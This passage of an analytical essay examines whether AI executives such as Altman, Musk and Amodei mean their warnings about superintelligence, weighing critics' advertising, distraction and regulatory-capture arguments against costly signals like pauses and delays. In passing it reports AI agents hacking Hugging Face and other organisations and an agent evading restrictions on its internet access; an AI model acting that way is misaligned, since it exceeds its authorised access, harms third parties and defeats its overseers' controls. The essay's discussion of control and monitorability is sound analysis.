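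Musk became less willing to discuss his 20 percent estimate for annihilation when asked, but his refusal to repeat the figure doesn't show that his estimate fell. He told Minton Beddoes that worrying about the danger was pointless, not that it had shrunk. He had also talked about abundance before, promising Cruz "extreme prosperity for all" in the same answer as the killer robots. At odds of 80 to 20, someone who discussed each outcome in proportion to its probability would talk about prosperity four times as much as annihilation.

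Musk may also have been unusually cheerful during the interview. The Economist recorded it the day before OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, according to MyJoyOnline. Musk responded to a post on X about that incident and other advances with "We are in the Singularity", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here, but an expert says*. That response could be read as either cheerful or gloomy.

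In September, when Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Musk posted "Dario is right". The post is hard to reconcile with his view in July that every option led to acceleration. He may have since decided that companies could slow down, or he may have been agreeing mainly with Amodei's call for outsiders to check each company's safety work, which resembles Musk's own plan for rivals to test one another's models.

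## Sam Altman's essays on superintelligence

Between January 2025 and November 2026, Altman wrote or co-wrote at least seven essays about where AI was heading, and OpenAI published another under the company's name. In 2025 he wrote mostly about how good superintelligence would be, but by the end of 2026 he wanted a limit on how intelligent it could become. He gives no odds for the dangers he describes, so we can judge whether his warnings faded only by which dangers he names and how much space he gives them.

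### Early 2025

In *Reflections*, Altman looked back on the first two years of ChatGPT. He posted the essay on his blog on 5 January 2025, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins 2025 with massive hype for AGI superintelligence* (2025). He wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it, and added that "with superintelligence, we can do anything else."

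One of the essay's 26 paragraphs is about safety. Altman's account of being fired by OpenAI's board in 2023 is about three times as long. In the safety paragraph, he writes that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually, so that society has time to adapt, and that OpenAI should be a leader in alignment research. Near the end of the essay, he adds that people need to act "with great care". He doesn't say what could go wrong, so the essay mentions safety but doesn't warn of existential risk.

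His next essay, *Three Observations*, came out on 9 February. It is mostly about the economics of AI. He estimates, for example, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls tenfold every year. About a tenth of the essay is about danger. He worries that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up", and that authoritarian governments might use AI to control their populations through mass surveillance.

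Mass surveillance of that kind would harm whole populations, so this is a catastrophe claim, but Altman uses it to argue for fewer restrictions. He expects some limits imposed for AGI safety to be unpopular, but says the general direction should still be towards giving individuals more power over the technology, including by open-sourcing more of it. He calls surveillance "the other likely path". The warning is as grave as many of Amodei's, but it isn't about AI escaping human control.

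### The two-step plan

Altman returned to superintelligence in *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June 2025. The essay begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return, but the rest of the essay is much more optimistic. Altman expects AI to find novel insights in 2026 and robots to do tasks in the real world perhaps a year later. He describes the help that AI already gives AI researchers as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He thinks living through these changes will probably feel "impressive but manageable".

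About a seventh of the essay concerns danger, nearly all of it in one passage near the end. Altman writes that there are serious challenges, and that the best path forward might have two steps:

1. Solve the alignment problem, so that people can "robustly guarantee" that AI systems act towards what humanity collectively wants over the long term.
2. Make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country have too much of it.

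The first step takes up about 70 of the essay's roughly 1,650 words, and more than half of those describe an example, social media feeds, which Altman calls misaligned AI. He says their algorithms understand people's short-term preferences very well and keep them scrolling, but do this by exploiting something in the brain that overrides their long-term preferences.

A feed is a good example in some ways. Without being malicious or conscious, it optimizes extremely well for the target its designers gave it, but that target differs from what its users would choose on reflection. Most readers have experienced this themselves.

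However, the example of the feed leaves out loss of control, which is the part of the problem that could be fatal. Even a feed that keeps people up late is still under human control, because they can close the app and the company can change the algorithm at any time.

Altman also writes that "a small misalignment" in ChatGPT, multiplied by hundreds of millions of people, can do a great deal of harm. Suppose a flaw wastes ten minutes a day for each of 300 million users. That comes to

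300,000,000 × 10 ÷ 60 = 50,000,000 hours a day.

Sam Altman's 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" warns that a small misalignment multiplied across hundreds of millions of people can do great harm, and it gives social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI. Such feeds waste a lot of time, but people survive them. Human extinction would more likely come from one failure that affected everybody than from a small harm repeated many times. Altman doesn't mention a failure of that kind, so the essay is at most a mention of AI safety, rather than a warning about extinction.

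Altman may have chosen a mild example because it was what really worried him. The episode description for *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), his onstage interview with the economist Tyler Cowen that October, lists "why accidental AI persuasion worries him more than intentional takeover" among the topics. An AI that unintentionally changes people's minds is much more like a social media feed than a Terminator.

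On 30 September, Altman (2025) announced Sora, OpenAI's app for making AI-generated videos and sharing them in a feed. He admitted to some trepidation, and said it was easy to imagine everyone ending up in an "RL-optimized slop feed", meaning worthless videos picked by an algorithm that has learned what holds people's attention. He said most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives were better for having used Sora, and that OpenAI would shut the app down if it couldn't meet that standard.

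Sora could pass that test even if it made life worse for 49 percent of its users. Altman also promised that if people truly wanted to "doom scroll and be angry", OpenAI would help them do it. That promise is hard to reconcile with his June definition of alignment, which put long-term preferences first.

### Reassurance or a condition

Altman's defenders can point out that he said people had to solve the safety issues before spreading superintelligence widely, and that he did not claim it would be safe. He also asked for a robust guarantee of alignment, a very demanding standard that someone who had stopped worrying about misaligned superintelligence would have no reason to set. On this reading, he kept his old concern and merely stated it briefly.

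Even people who were very worried about extinction disagreed about the passage. Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, wrote that he was most concerned that people might be unable to align superintelligence with any goal, whereas Altman had made the difficulty sound like choosing long-term goals over short-term ones. Jeffrey Ladish, a safety researcher, replied that anyone who can align AI with a long-term goal can align it with some goal, so the target "doesn't seem wrong", though he still thought Altman was wildly optimistic. Lifland answered that the social media example gave the wrong impression.

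The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote the most thorough criticism of Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity". In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, he thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts and then objected to most of them. His main complaint was that Altman was trying to convince people that everything would be fine, "when very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine". He summarized Altman's plan as solving alignment, making superintelligence cheap and then muddling through, and said Altman gave no hint of how to solve alignment or that it might be hard.

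thezvi also argued that the two steps conflict. The first has AI pursue what people collectively want, while the second gives each user a lot of freedom, and users often want things that the collective doesn't. Altman's answer is that society should set broad bounds, and that the sooner it starts discussing them the better. thezvi considered this passing the buck. He was more sympathetic to Altman's silence about economic policy in a much richer world, since proposing painful trade-offs before anyone has to make them mostly makes enemies.

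He most sharply criticized Altman's claim that people can adapt to almost anything. He wrote that some changes are like decapitation, because nobody adapts to being dead. Altman could reply that he relied on adaptation only in the second step, once AI was aligned, and that mistakes with aligned AI should be survivable.

That reply works only if the steps happen in that order. Altman wrote that the takeoff had already started, and nobody had solved alignment. He didn't say what OpenAI would do if it was ready to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to align it. Without that commitment, the first step is more a hope than a condition, so thezvi's reading is better. A reader new to the subject would learn from the essay that alignment comes first, but not that failing at it might kill everyone.

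Other readers also took the essay as reassurance. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from fasterplease, a newsletter that favours faster growth, said the essay should be read as an attempt to persuade as well as inform, starting with a title that suggests the effects of superintelligence will be manageable. In April 2026, Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* said the essay's central thesis seemed to be "that AI is all upside". This is unfair, since Altman mentions both lost jobs and alignment, but it shows how easily a reader could miss the warning.

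*The Gentle Singularity* is a clear retreat from Altman's earlier warnings about existential risk, although most of that retreat had already happened by the time of *The Intelligence Age* in September 2024. In early 2023, Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that some people thought the risks of AGI were fictitious, but that OpenAI would operate "as if these risks are existential". He also hoped to avoid situations in which people had only one chance to get things right. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's then chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international authority to focus on "reducing existential risk".

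### November and December 2025

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, published on 6 November 2025, was much more direct than the June essay. OpenAI wrote that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic", and that the whole field might have to decide whether to slow down as it got closer to recursive self-improvement. It also said, as the June essay had not, that "obviously" nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to align and control it.

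About a third of the post deals with danger or how to prevent it, including a claim about catastrophe made in the company's name rather than Altman's. OpenAI asks for little new law. It says that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, today's systems need hardly any extra regulation. If superintelligence arrives faster than society can adapt, OpenAI says, ordinary regulation probably won't do much, and companies will have to work closely with the agencies of several governments.

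Five weeks later, Altman marked the company's tenth anniversary in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025). He wrote that he had never felt more optimistic and believed OpenAI was "almost certain to build superintelligence" within another ten years. He said the world had done a good job so far of mitigating the potential downsides and needed to keep doing so, but he didn't name them. In the four essays he signed in 2025, he never warned that AI might escape human control, though the optimism in this one may reflect the anniversary rather than a change in his views since 2023.

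### The danger returns in 2026

About a third of *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, discusses risks. Altman's main fear was that a few companies would control superintelligence. He also said that a very capable model might make it easier to create a new pathogen, and that OpenAI had to prevent "catastrophic harm". He expected periods when the company would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious alignment problems before going further.

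Altman recalled that OpenAI had once been nervous about releasing GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and called this "a misplaced worry". Such experiences may help explain why he sounded so relaxed in 2025. But GPT-2 was harmless mainly because it couldn't do much, so this experience isn't a strong reason to relax about superintelligence.

On 8 June 2026, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that automating everything would be unfulfilling and that "it would be dangerous". They wanted an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown in frontier AI development so that safety and alignment could keep pace. But the first of OpenAI's three goals was to build an automated AI researcher, and they thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They argued that alignment is so hard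 that people will need AI's help to solve it. But a system that can speed up alignment research can also speed up the research that makes AI more powerful, so the plan makes people safer only if it speeds up alignment research more.

On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Altman warned on X that things could go very badly in two ways. "First, we could lose control of the future to AI," he wrote, according to ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026). Second, one person, company or country could gain too much power. He called the route between these dangers "a narrow middle path". A strong authority could hold back dangerous AI but might itself become too powerful, while spreading AI widely would prevent that but make the technology harder to control.

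Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reports that Altman also said AI progress should be slower than it could be, but that pacing AI did not mean stopping it. Sixteen months earlier, he had told senators that slowing down was in nobody's interest.

Insider.gr's *Νέο «καμπανάκι» Άλτμαν για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that, hours before these posts, Altman described the risk of AI wiping out humanity as fairly serious. However, the article paraphrases him and does not quote him, and he said nothing so strong in his essays.

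The last of those essays, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, came out on 30 November 2026 under the names of Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It is under 600 words, and most of it is about how people could lose control of superintelligence and how to prevent that. The shares in the table are rough because deciding whether a sentence concerns danger takes judgement, for example when the sentence is about shared standards.

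| Date | Text | Share about danger | Worst danger named | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2025 | *Reflections* | Under a tenth | None | Safety mention |
| 9 February 2025 | *Three Observations* | About a tenth | Authoritarian control through mass surveillance | Catastrophe claim |
| 10 June 2025 | *The Gentle Singularity* | About a seventh | Misaligned AI that harms many people slightly | Safety mention |
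| 6 November 2025 | *AI progress and recommendations* | About a third | "Potentially catastrophic" superintelligence | Catastrophe claim |
| 11 December 2025 | *Ten years* | A couple of sentences | Unnamed "downsides" | Safety mention |
| 26 April 2026 | *Our principles* | About a third | "Catastrophic harm", including new pathogens | Catastrophe claim |
| 8 June 2026 | *Built for broad benefit* | About a quarter | "Catastrophic risk" from frontier AI | Catastrophe claim |
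| 30 November 2026 | *People must remain in control of the future* | About three quarters | Humanity losing control of its future | Catastrophe claim |

The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in any of the eight texts. The last text comes closest to the idea because it mentions losing control for good, which would be an existential catastrophe.

### Why solving alignment might not be enough

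The most important difference between the two essays is about alignment. In June 2025 Altman treated it as the main obstacle and wrote that once people had solved it, they could concentrate on making superintelligence cheap. In November 2026 he and Brockman wrote that even if people build perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

Suppose a is the probability that people solve alignment, and c is the probability that they stay in control if they do. Leaving aside the chance that they stay in control of misaligned AI, the probability that they keep control is

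a × c.

The 2025 plan addresses a and in effect assumes that c is 1. The 2026 essay says that c is less than 1 and falls as AI gets further ahead of people. To use invented figures, if a were 90 percent and c were 80 percent, people would have a 72 percent chance of keeping control, compared with 90 percent if c were 1. More alignment research can raise a, but on this argument people must also limit how far ahead AI gets to keep c high.

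An obvious objection is that people want to remain in control, so a perfectly aligned AI would want that for them too. It would explain its actions and avoid any that people couldn't understand. An AI that took control anyway would not be perfectly aligned.

Altman and Brockman don't answer this, but they could answer it in two ways. They could say that people would have no means of checking, because someone who can't understand what an AI is doing can't tell perfect alignment from a good imitation. Or they could point to the danger Amodei had discussed five days earlier, that people might willingly hand over their decisions. The AI would be doing what people wanted at every step, but they would end up unable to run their own affairs. Altman's worry about accidental persuasion fits this second answer quite well.

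Part of the argument had already appeared in OpenAI's post of November 2025, which said that developers must be able to "align and control" superintelligence, as though these were two tasks. Altman and Brockman added the conclusion that people should limit the technology even if alignment goes perfectly.

### How the limit would work

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* had suggested a different limit, in which developers might agree to cap how much AI capability grows each year. Such a cap would only delay superintelligence. If capability could be measured on a single scale and grew by 10 percent a year, it would double in a little over seven years and be more than a hundred times as great after fifty years.

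The 2026 proposal limits the level instead of the rate. The ceiling can be written as

H + m,

where H is human capability and m is the margin by which AI may exceed it. Society would raise m as its confidence in safety and alignment techniques grew. If its confidence never grew, AI would have to stay where it was relative to people.

Altman and Brockman say the limits could also rise as human capabilities grow, but they don't say whether those capabilities include what a person can do with an AI assistant. If they do, every better assistant raises the limits for the next one, so the limits restrict very little.

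To measure capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the n tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

(1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n).

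A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would mean that perplexity could not fall below some value.

Pachocki called for shared measures of progress in an essay on 22 November, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. He concedes that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a total probability of 1 in 2⁶⁰⁰. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their perplexities per token are 64 (2⁶) and 16 (2⁴). Laboratories could correct for this by agreeing on a common unit and a common text.

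His other, more serious concession is that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. A model could therefore become much better at solving problems without getting any closer to the limit. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published scores, because the scores come from the company's internal code. And although the limit is supposed to be relative to people, perplexity compares models with one another.

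The first threshold would depend mainly on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. This seems a better choice because it addresses the danger directly. OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, so a developer that wanted to continue would first have to reverse that trend or find a way around it.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would verify that laboratories respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. The essay gives governments no specific role. Amodei's essay of the same day would put limits into law, while Altman and Brockman rely on laboratories agreeing among themselves. In a post on X reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called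 the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot. He also said that being excited about it did not come naturally to him, because he loved technological acceleration.

Altman and Brockman end by writing that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. Less than a year earlier, Altman had thought OpenAI was almost certain to build superintelligence. These views are consistent if he was confident that OpenAI would find a way to keep people in control. But the promise constrains OpenAI only if someone can tell when building superintelligence would mean giving up that control, and for now OpenAI makes that judgment itself.

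## The case that the warnings serve the companies

Altman and Brockman promised that OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than human control, but the company didn't have to give up anything that day. Some critics think most of the leaders' warnings likewise require no sacrifice, and others think they are profitable. A chief executive who says his product might end humanity is also saying that it is immensely powerful. That may attract investors and ambitious engineers, and governments may ask the product's makers to help write the rules. Leaders with these incentives would have kept warning after 2024 whether or not they were afraid, so their continued warnings don't show that they meant them.

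Critics disagree about how the warnings benefit the companies. Some say the warnings help sell AI, some say they keep regulation away, and some say they bring about regulation that only large companies can afford to comply with.

### Fear as advertising

On the All-In podcast in May 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of exaggerating for publicity. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic, he agreed that people could legitimately worry about superintelligence escaping control, but thought Anthropic announced the most sensational version of each real concern to win headlines.

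Anthropic prospered while Amodei was warning people. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that its annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July. During those months he predicted that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, which an employer might well hear as a sales pitch. However, most of the revenue came from companies that build Claude into their own products and can test its quality themselves. A warning of mass death also seems less likely to sell them software.

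Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, argued in December 2024 that if fear of extinction sold AI, the richest technology companies would have been spreading that fear. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, yet almost none of their leaders did so. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, told The New Yorker that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". In 2014, according to a book Lovely cites, Zuckerberg tried to get Musk to tone down his warnings because he didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would harm the world.

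This argument is strong for the largest companies but weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon already had customers and capital when the AI boom began, while the two start-ups had to find both. A frightening story might help a start-up raise its first billion dollars but only alarm an established firm's customers. Lovely answers that if AI companies ever needed such fears to attract investors and engineers, they no longer do. If so, advertising would explain their early warnings better than those of 2026.

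### Fear as a distraction

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, thinks the warnings are meant to keep regulators busy. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) starts with the tobacco executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence about smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives have found a new method, drawing attention to enormous future dangers. This makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, he argues, and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it.

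He points out that official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. By September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the words of the Center for AI Safety's statement, and seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act.

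The dates fit Kayser-Bril's account, but ChatGPT also came out between 2021 and 2023 and could have changed officials' minds without help from executives. Kayser-Bril doubts that there was a secret plan, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked. He also says the nuclear industry always played down its catastrophic risks. That is a reason to doubt the strategy, because governments could well believe an industry that says its product may kill everyone, and restrict it.

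Several philosophers have examined this argument step by step. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it with two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, turns companies' public discussion towards future risks, and makes politicians legislate for future AI.
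2. If it does these things, it distracts people from the harms AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and also explains the increased fear. Executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, but they usually minimised the risks. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what one would expect if the argument were correct. The second premise depends on the assumption that attention to one danger must come at the expense of another. Swoboda and colleagues accept that this sometimes happens, for example when researchers have to choose between two kinds of safety work.

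One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, so they are not entirely neutral. Their analysis also concerns the effects of the warnings more than the motives behind them, and the two can differ, since a company could try to distract people and fail.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. This is fairly strong evidence about public opinion but weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time and can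 pass only so many laws.

### Rules that large companies can afford

Other critics think the companies want regulation. Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself instead of the public. Suppose a new law costs every AI company $20 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but 20 percent for one with sales of $100 million. If the small company leaves the market, the large one may gain more from losing a competitor than it spends on complying with the law.

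Nvidia made this accusation in 2025, during a dispute between Huang and Amodei, when it complained about "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source", meaning models that anyone can download and modify (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). That October, Sacks accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). By August 2026, Sacks was attacking Hassabis's proposed standards body, which Sacks said Amodei was also behind. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices known for long queues, and predicted that it would slow American companies until China won.

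The most specific version of the accusation concerns Anthropic's business model. In the opinion column *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) argues that Anthropic makes its money by keeping its models closed, so models that anyone can download, and the people who champion them, threaten it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a related objection to Amodei's November essay from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up. He said that rules for laboratories with "armies of lawyers" let those laboratories write the rules and shut everyone else out.

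Amodei answered Huang on the Big Technology podcast on 30 July 2025. According to Amodei, Huang had accused him of thinking that only he can build AI safely and therefore wanting to control the whole industry. Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". He said he understood well why people want the benefits of AI quickly, because his father had died of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 percent to about 95 percent within a few years. He said he wanted a "race to the top" in which companies copy one another's safety practices, and that Anthropic shared its safety research for that purpose. Anthropic added that he had called for a national transparency standard that would also bind the company.

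The death of Amodei's father may explain why he cares, but it doesn't affect who would profit from the rules. The fact that the rules would bind Anthropic isn't a full answer either, because capture often works through rules that bind everyone. His November 2026 proposals are a better answer. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, they would apply only to companies at the frontier, so the company with $100 million in sales would probably pay nothing. They could still burden a rival just reaching the frontier, or a developer of very capable open models, who can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. But Anthropic's strongest competitors, Google and OpenAI, can both afford the legal costs.

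The accusers have financial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips whose export Amodei wants to restrict, and its financial interest is as good a reason to discount its reassurances as his is to discount his warnings.

The distraction and capture arguments also conflict. Kayser-Bril thinks the warnings stave off binding rules, while Sacks thinks they lead to them. A company might want different things in Brussels and Washington, or in 2023 and 2026, but a single warning can hardly be meant mainly to prevent rules and mainly to bring them about.

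### Sincere people can also profit

Lovely thinks the leaders are sincere, mainly because their fear is older than their companies. Altman's 2015 blog post, for example, came out nearly a year before OpenAI was formally founded. An employee at one of the leading companies told Lovely that they had discussed the concern privately with "basically everyone relevant" and usually found it genuine. Albergotti likewise concluded, from long experience of corporate spin, that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

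This makes it unlikely that the leaders invented the danger to sell AI, but someone may keep repeating a sincere fear because it has become useful. The commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried about alignment but still calls the company hypocritical. He thinks Anthropic makes it acceptable for anyone to build AI by making the problem look solvable. Lawfare argues more mildly that policymakers should consider Amodei's views but remember his "significant skin in the game".

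Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a criticism that doesn't depend on motives. They argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasters have neither past extinctions by AI nor an accepted theory from which to calculate the odds. If they are right, a chief executive may know more than outsiders about his newest model but has no special knowledge of the odds of extinction. Amodei's estimate of 25 percent and Musk's of 20 percent could therefore be guesses even if they are sincere.

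Héctor Pérez-Urbina of the University of Cambridge looked for patterns in what AI executives write. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, began with 19 influential executives and investors and found 32 suitable texts, each at least 750 words long and published since 2017. He kept two texts by each of the seven people who had written most on the subject. He then marked sentences that expressed or challenged an excessive faith in technology, along with responses to concerns about AI, and gave some kinds of sentence double weight. After adjusting for length, he gave each text the score

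PRO − ANTI,

so a text with 10 points for that faith and 5 against it scores 5.

In 13 of the 14 texts, the writer acknowledged a risk and then managed, justified or resolved it in a way that favoured technology. The other text, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, acknowledged no risks. Five of the seven writers became more enthusiastic over time. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* was among the most enthusiastic texts, and a 2023 speech by Amodei on Anthropic's safety policy was the most sceptical.

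This suggests executives often use a risk to introduce a product or a technical solution. But someone who sincerely feared AI would also name a danger and propose a remedy, so the pattern doesn't show a motive. The scores measure faith in technology, not extinction claims, and two texts are too few to show how a writer changed. Pérez-Urbina collected the texts in March 2025, before Amodei's and Altman's 2026 essays, and found no eligible ones by Hassabis or Musk. He ends by urging readers to compare what the companies say about safety with what they do.

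### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs the speaker nothing and the audience can't verify it. A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for someone who was only pretending. Suppose an act costs a company c and brings it a benefit b, such as a better reputation or more favourable laws. A company that cares only about profit will do it if b is greater than c. A company whose leaders also fear a catastrophe will place some extra value, v, on reducing the danger. The act distinguishes the two companies only if

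b < c < b + v.

A company loses almost nothing by giving a warning in an interview, so it would give one whether or not it believed it. It would lose a lot from a long delay, but even that proves little about its sincerity if the publicity is worth more than the lost time.

It also matters whether an incident forced the company to act. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or cynical, and that a sincere company would delay its next model with a probability of 60 percent and a cynical one with a probability of 20 percent. If the company delays, the probability that it is sincere rises to

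0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%.

After its AI has attacked another business, even a cynical company has good reason to stop, if only to avoid lawsuits. If a sincere company would then delay with 95 percent probability and a cynical one with 80 percent, a delay raises the probability that the company is sincere only from 50 to about 54 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why a delay that nobody forced is better evidence of sincerity.

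The rival explanations therefore predict different behaviour. If the warnings are advertising, companies should make sacrifices only when the publicity is worth more to them. If they are a distraction, companies should talk about the future while opposing binding rules now. If they are meant to achieve regulatory capture, companies should ask for binding rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves. Leaders who mean what they say should sometimes accept losses before anything has gone wrong, and support rules that would be expensive for their own companies.

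Critics have to make such predictions in advance, because self-interest can otherwise explain anything the companies do. For example, most of the leading companies told the White House very little about danger in March 2025, and a cynic could say that they benefited from saying little then and from issuing warnings later.

It is also hard to test whether company leaders believe their warnings. Anthropic's strategy is to improve the AI industry by working at its frontier, so its leaders could sincerely fear AI and still race to build it.

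### Delays, pauses and a dropped pledge

| Act | Cost to the company | Did an incident force it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet for longer, February 2025 | Almost a week during a funding round | No, its own staff raised the alarm |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February 2026 | None; the change removed a possible future cost | No |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | It followed the attack on Hugging Face |
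| OpenAI pauses more work and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A release planned for October | An agent had evaded internet restrictions, and the model had done badly in safety tests |
| Anthropic delays its next model, announced in November 2026 | At least six weeks | No, according to Anthropic |

Anthropic's clearest early sacrifice was a short delay that no incident had forced. In February 2025 its safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. He ordered more tests, even though he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion and competitors were preparing their own models, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which cites Bloomberg. After almost a week the team decided that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision painful.

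The best evidence for this view came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. The old policy required stronger protections for more dangerous models. If Anthropic couldn't provide them in time, it had to weaken the model or postpone its release. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

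A promise to pause requires nothing of a company until the time comes to pause. If the company can rewrite the promise whenever keeping it becomes burdensome, the promise commits it to little. Anthropic benefited from such a promise for more than two years, then withdrew it as its models were becoming powerful enough for it to matter. The defence that a company pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful rivals is serious, but it was just as true when Anthropic made the promise.

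OpenAI's pauses were costly, but they are hard to interpret because they followed incidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares models for release. In September, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It also halted the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour.

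An agent that ignores its instructions is a bad product, so a company with only commercial motives might also have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The September pause is better evidence of real concern, because OpenAI paused much more than the training run that had caused the problem. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to pause, since it had already had one public disaster that summer and another would have done it serious harm.

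Anthropic's delay in November passes this test more easily. The company was under some outside pressure, having disclosed in July that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. But Amodei wrote that neither a security incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, six weeks would be nearly half its lead. It would be an eighth to a quarter of Anthropic's lead over Chinese models, which he put 6 to 12 months behind. Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October. Anthropic also paused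 the general release of new frontier models. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

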